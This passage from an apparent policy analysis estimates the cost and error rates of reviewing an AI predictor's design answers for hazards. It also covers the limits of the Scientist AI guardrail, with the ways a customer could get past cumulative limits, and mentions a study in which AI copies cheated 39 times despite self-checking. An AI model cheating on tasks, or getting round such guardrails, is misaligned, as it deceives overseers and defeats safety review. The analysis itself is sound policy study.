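Secrecy would also limit knowledge of AI to fewer people. Fist and colleagues say that much of the best evidence about how AI improves, and how far companies have automated their own research, already stays inside those companies. They want the companies to publish more of it so that outside experts can contribute to safety work and governments can prepare. They think leading companies in both the United States and China already understand most of this information well, so publishing it would have little effect on the competition between them. They would make an exception for breakthroughs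 that foreign rivals lack, and dangerous design insights would most likely fall under that exception. They oppose a legal duty to publish the science but support laws on reporting risks. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

The worry about concentration is strongest if a government classifies new algorithms but lets a few approved companies keep developing them. Those companies and the government would share a growing body of knowledge that nobody else could check. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of permanent authoritarian rule as high if the US government ran a national AI project, and as moderate under an international halt. A halt would stop the companies too, so they would have less new knowledge to keep secret. Scher and colleagues write that without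 a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

Even so, their agreement would give two governments a veto over changes to the rules on everyone else's research. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. He thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, but that some of the other measures would need extremely careful safeguards. The risk is probably greatest with software that monitors researchers' computers and classifiers that scan everything people ask an AI system. These are also among the few measures that could detect a predictor revealing a dangerous design.

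## A worked example: ten thousand design answers a day

Suppose a company runs a predictor that answers 10,000 questions a day about how to build AI agents. No such predictor exists, so every figure in this section about its answers, reviewers and customers is an assumption. The figures for real institutions come from named sources.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers a day | 10,000 |
| Hazardous share | 2%, or 200 answers |
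| Time to review one answer | 15 minutes |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 95%, on hazardous and harmless answers alike |

In this example, an answer is hazardous if it would help someone build a much more capable agent and if a careful expert with unlimited time would restrict it.

### One day of review

At 15 minutes each, 10,000 answers take 2,500 hours to review, a day's work for about 310 people. The predictor also runs at weekends, so if each reviewer works 220 days a year, the company needs about 520 reviewers who understand agent design. That is a tenth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate the top AI companies have. Fifteen minutes is probably optimistic, since experts normally need hours to classify a technical text for export purposes. At two hours an answer, reviewing each day's answers would take 2,500 people a full day.

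The reviewers catch 190 of the 200 hazardous answers and miss 10. They also wrongly restrict 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Of the 680 answers they restrict, 72% are harmless, because harmless answers outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1 and a small error rate on the larger group produces more restrictions than a high success rate on the smaller one. If h is the hazardous share and a is the accuracy:

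harmless share of restricted answers = (1 − h)(1 − a) / [(1 − h)(1 − a) + h·a]

| Hazardous share | Accuracy | Hazardous answers missed | Harmless answers restricted | Harmless share of restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.5 | 500 | 98% |
| 2% | 80% | 40 | 1,960 | 92% |
| 2% | 95% | 10 | 490 | 72% |
| 2% | 99% | 2 | 98 | 33% |
| 5% | 95% | 25 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 50 | 450 | 32% |

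When reviewers' error rate equals the share of answers that are hazardous, exactly half of the answers they restrict are harmless. If 2% of answers are hazardous, reviewers must be more than 98% accurate for most of the answers they restrict to be hazardous.

Reviewers can also trade one kind of mistake for the other. If the company told them to restrict anything doubtful, they might catch 99% of the hazardous answers and let through only 90% of the harmless ones. They would then miss two hazardous answers a day and restrict 980 harmless ones.

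The assumption that reviewers are 95% accurate may be the most generous of the four. The American biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's bird flu paper, so at most two-thirds of the voters were right, even after months of study and a classified briefing. Nobody can calculate the board's accuracy, because nobody knows which side was right. The company would have the same problem, though it could measure how often its reviewers agree. Two reviewers who are each 95% accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated, give the same verdict on 90.5% of answers. If they agree less often than that, at least one of them is less than 95% accurate. But a high rate of agreement would prove little, because the reviewers may make the same mistakes.

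### Letting software read first

The company would probably have software read every answer and send only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. The US government is also moving toward using software to help classify its own secrets. In 2018 the National Archives announced a report that urged agencies to use modern technology in classification, and the Pentagon's pilot of AI classification tools is due to produce a limited version by early April 2027.

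If the software is 95% accurate, it flags 680 answers a day, which 21 people can read. If those people are also 95% accurate, they restrict about 180 hazardous answers and 25 harmless ones, so only 12% of the restricted answers are harmless. But the number of hazardous answers missed nearly doubles, to about 20 a day, because people wrongly clear some that the software had caught.

Those results hold only if the software and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. The software presumably flags the harmless answers that look dangerous, and reviewers will find those hard to judge too. If reviewers are only 80% accurate on flagged answers, they restrict 152 hazardous answers and 98 harmless ones, and 48 hazardous answers reach customers.

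The software may also miss the same dangers as the predictor. The Scientist AI guardrail is a copy of the predictor, so it would probably overlook any danger that the predictor does not understand. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude checked its own copies, but 39 cases of cheating still occurred.

### What real institutions handle

American officials make two kinds of classification decision. In an original decision, an official judges for the first time that information is secret. In a derivative decision, someone applies an earlier judgement to a new document. In fiscal 2016, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions (National Archives, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President*, 2017) and 55,206,368 derivative decisions (Price, 2017, in *National Archives*).

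Neither number is very reliable. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted that the total for original decisions was the lowest ever reported, down from more than 230,000 a year a decade earlier, but warned against reading much into the fall. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Information Security Oversight Office conceded that agencies only estimate their derivative decisions and struggle to do so accurately. The office put the yearly cost of the whole system at over $18.39 billion in its fiscal 2017 report. In the following year's report, it described a reform of its data collection that would take several years.

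Export licensing has more recent figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* says the agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 the year before. It calls this expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days. Senators disagreed in a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), comparing the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and saying the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. Chip companies have waited longer, with an industry average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

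The table sets these workloads against the assumed predictor, which gives one answer every 8.6 seconds.

| Real workload | Items | Time the predictor takes to give as many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers before the US board, 2011–12 | 2 in about half a year | 17 seconds |
| Export licence applications, 2025 | About 30,500 | 3 days |
| Original classification decisions, fiscal 2016 | 39,240 | 4 days |
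| Patent applications screened for secrecy, fiscal 1979 | 107,409 | 11 days |
| Derivative classification decisions, fiscal 2016 | 55.2 million | 15 years |

The derivative figure is the important exception. The predictor's 3.65 million answers a year would add less than 7% to the number of documents that officials and contractors already mark by following instructions. A government can handle this volume when it has already made the difficult judgements, but the predictor's most valuable answers would be the ones that nobody had judged before.

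### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. The papers cover 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports an MIT mathematician's objection that nobody has verified this.

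The imaginary predictor would produce 722 design answers, as many as there are papers, in less than two hours, although each answer would be far shorter than a paper. One of the papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. If an expert needs a 40-hour week to read each paper, one person would take about 16 years to read them all once.

Mathematicians have better tools for checking results than reviewers of agent designs would have. The programming language Lean lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes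 problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The Lean version did not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

People made slower progress. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read thirty of the papers in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after the release because a sign error in one invalidated two others that relied on it. It also revised 14 other papers.

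A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, not that it is safe to publish. No software can certify that a design answer is harmless, and even its correctness is hard to check because someone may have to build the agent to find out. Most of the mathematics is harmless, so OpenAI could publish first and correct its mistakes later, but a company that wrongly releases a hazardous design answer cannot take it back.

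### Five ways to handle the batch

Congress could create a born-secret category for agent design, modelled on Restricted Data. But the company would still have to recognize that an answer falls into the category before the customer reads it, which would again require the 2,500 hours of review.

Written guides would speed up the review of familiar topics. But if 1% of answers raised a topic that no guide covers, officials would face 100 new topics a day, or 36,500 a year. That is nearly as many original classification decisions as the US government reported in fiscal 2016. If each took the 90 days that the nuclear rules allow, 9,000 topics would be waiting at any time, and the company would have to treat all of them as secret.

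A single expert panel would be too slow. At the bird flu board's pace, it would need 50 years to review one day's hazardous answers, and someone would first have to pick them out. Many small panels would do better. If three reviewers read every answer, the majority decides, and their mistakes are unrelated, accuracy rises from 95% to 99.3%. The panels would then miss one or two hazardous answers a day and restrict about 70 harmless ones. This would take 7,500 hours of work a day, or about 940 people.

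If each release needed its own licence, the company would apply to the Commerce Department before sending any answer its software had flagged. That would mean 680 applications a day and about 248,000 a year, eight times as many as the department processed in 2025. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, the department may refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. If they disagree, the application goes to an operating committee and then, if necessary, to a higher advisory committee.

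The batch would stall at the referral, because specialists in several agencies would have to read each answer. If each took the 2025 average of 62 days, about 42,000 answers would be pending. The department approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, and 72% of the flagged answers are harmless, so most customers would eventually get their answers, though many would no longer need them by then.

Licensing the predictor itself would replace all these decisions with one, but testing is the obstacle, because officials must judge the predictor's future answers from a sample. If they read 1,000 answers and find none hazardous, they can be 95% confident only that the hazardous share is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 30 hazardous answers a day. To show that the rate is below one a day, they would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a hazard. That would take 7,500 hours, or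 about 31 people working for the 30 days that the August 2026 framework allows.

This takes much less work than the other methods. But it assumes that officials ask the same kinds of questions as customers, and a customer looking for a dangerous insight will not ask typical questions. This predictor would fail the test anyway, because 2% of its answers are hazardous. Officials would then have to refuse the service, even though 98% of its answers are harmless, or license it with conditions that would need some form of review.

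Under managed access, a committee vets each customer instead of reviewing each answer. Suppose the predictor has 2,000 customers who each ask five questions a day, and vetting a customer takes two hours. Vetting them all takes 4,000 hours once, which is less than the work of reviewing two days of answers. But after approval, nobody can see what customers do with what they learn. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking a hazardous answer in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

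Choosing the customers also causes resentment. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of certain quantum field theories, another famous open problem, and gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. A day earlier, an independent group that advises on AI and mathematics had told companies not to choose in advance who sees their results. *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, lists the group's reasons as unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. The group preferred scientific repositories outside the companies' control. Using those repositories would be a poor way to keep a design insight from spreading, but the three objections would still apply to a company that picks which AI developers get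 one.

### Harmless answers that combine

All of this review treats each answer separately, so it would miss a set like the gardener's ten yes-or-no answers or the compiled public facts in the *Progressive* case.

Reviewers cannot check every combination. The day's 9,800 harmless answers form about 48 million pairs, and reading those at 15 minutes each would take 12 million hours. Most pairs don't matter, because no single customer receives both answers. A customer who asks five questions a day receives ten pairs, so the 2,000 customers receive 20,000 pairs, which is still twice the original workload. After a year, each customer has 1,825 answers, which form about 1.7 million pairs. A dangerous combination may also need more than two answers.

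Software could instead keep a running total for each customer. The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI design evaluates each answer separately. Suppose its log-odds threshold for a named harm is 0.69, which means doubling the odds, and a customer asks ten questions whose answers each raise the log-odds by 0.5. The guardrail lets all ten answers through. If their effects add, the log-odds rise by 5, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes about one in 6,700.

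If the designers applied the threshold to each customer's total, and an ordinary answer added even 0.001, an honest customer who asked five questions a day would reach the limit in less than five months and get no more answers. If the designers raised the limit or let old answers drop out of the total, a patient customer could get around the limit by waiting. A customer could also open several accounts, or share answers with a colleague who has an account.

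One paper in the mathematics release relies on two other new papers in it. The paper is on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can determine if certain equations have solutions, and Leech and colleagues describe the two papers it relies on as unconfirmed. Readers can trace this dependence through the paper's citations, but a list of design answers would not show a reviewer which ones belong together.

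### When another predictor gives the same answer

Restricting an answer protects the insight only until someone gets it elsewhere. Outsiders took about 3 to 16 years to rediscover the four cryptographic ideas that agencies and IBM had kept secret. AI systems may make rediscovery considerably faster.

The evidence so far is suggestive but messy. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it put its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The model then produced the Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours. This resembles Clifford Cocks's half hour at GCHQ, since in both cases someone knew a solution was possible before looking for it.

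But OpenAI may have known more than that. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If the allegation is true, the case is a leak and provides little evidence about independent rediscovery.

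Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's conclusion that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao worries that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. A company restricting a design insight would therefore have to hide the insight's existence as well as its content.

The other evidence is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a remark that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable both proved the same open result. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, a Japanese summary of a November talk by the former OpenAI futurist Joshua Achiam, reports his view that secrecy will protect less than it used to. It also says that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings on its own, but gives no example.

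Open models matter most here because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards, so no company can refuse their users. Scher roughly estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's June comparison, but part of that test was easy enough for a much weaker model, so it does not measure the gap on difficult problems.

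If open models trail by six months, a restriction on the company's own predictor protects an insight for about six months, however accurate the reviewers are. The protection could last longer, because a second predictor gives the answer only if someone asks the right question. It could also end sooner if several companies run predictors. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance per month of giving the same answer to someone. The insight then has an even chance of staying secret for about 13 months with one rival, but for less than three months with five.

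If rivals would soon give out half of the 190 hazardous answers that the company's reviewers catch each day, the company's restrictions protect only the other 95. The company still restricts 490 harmless answers a day, and it cannot tell which 95 hazardous answers it is protecting, because rivals give their answers privately to other people.
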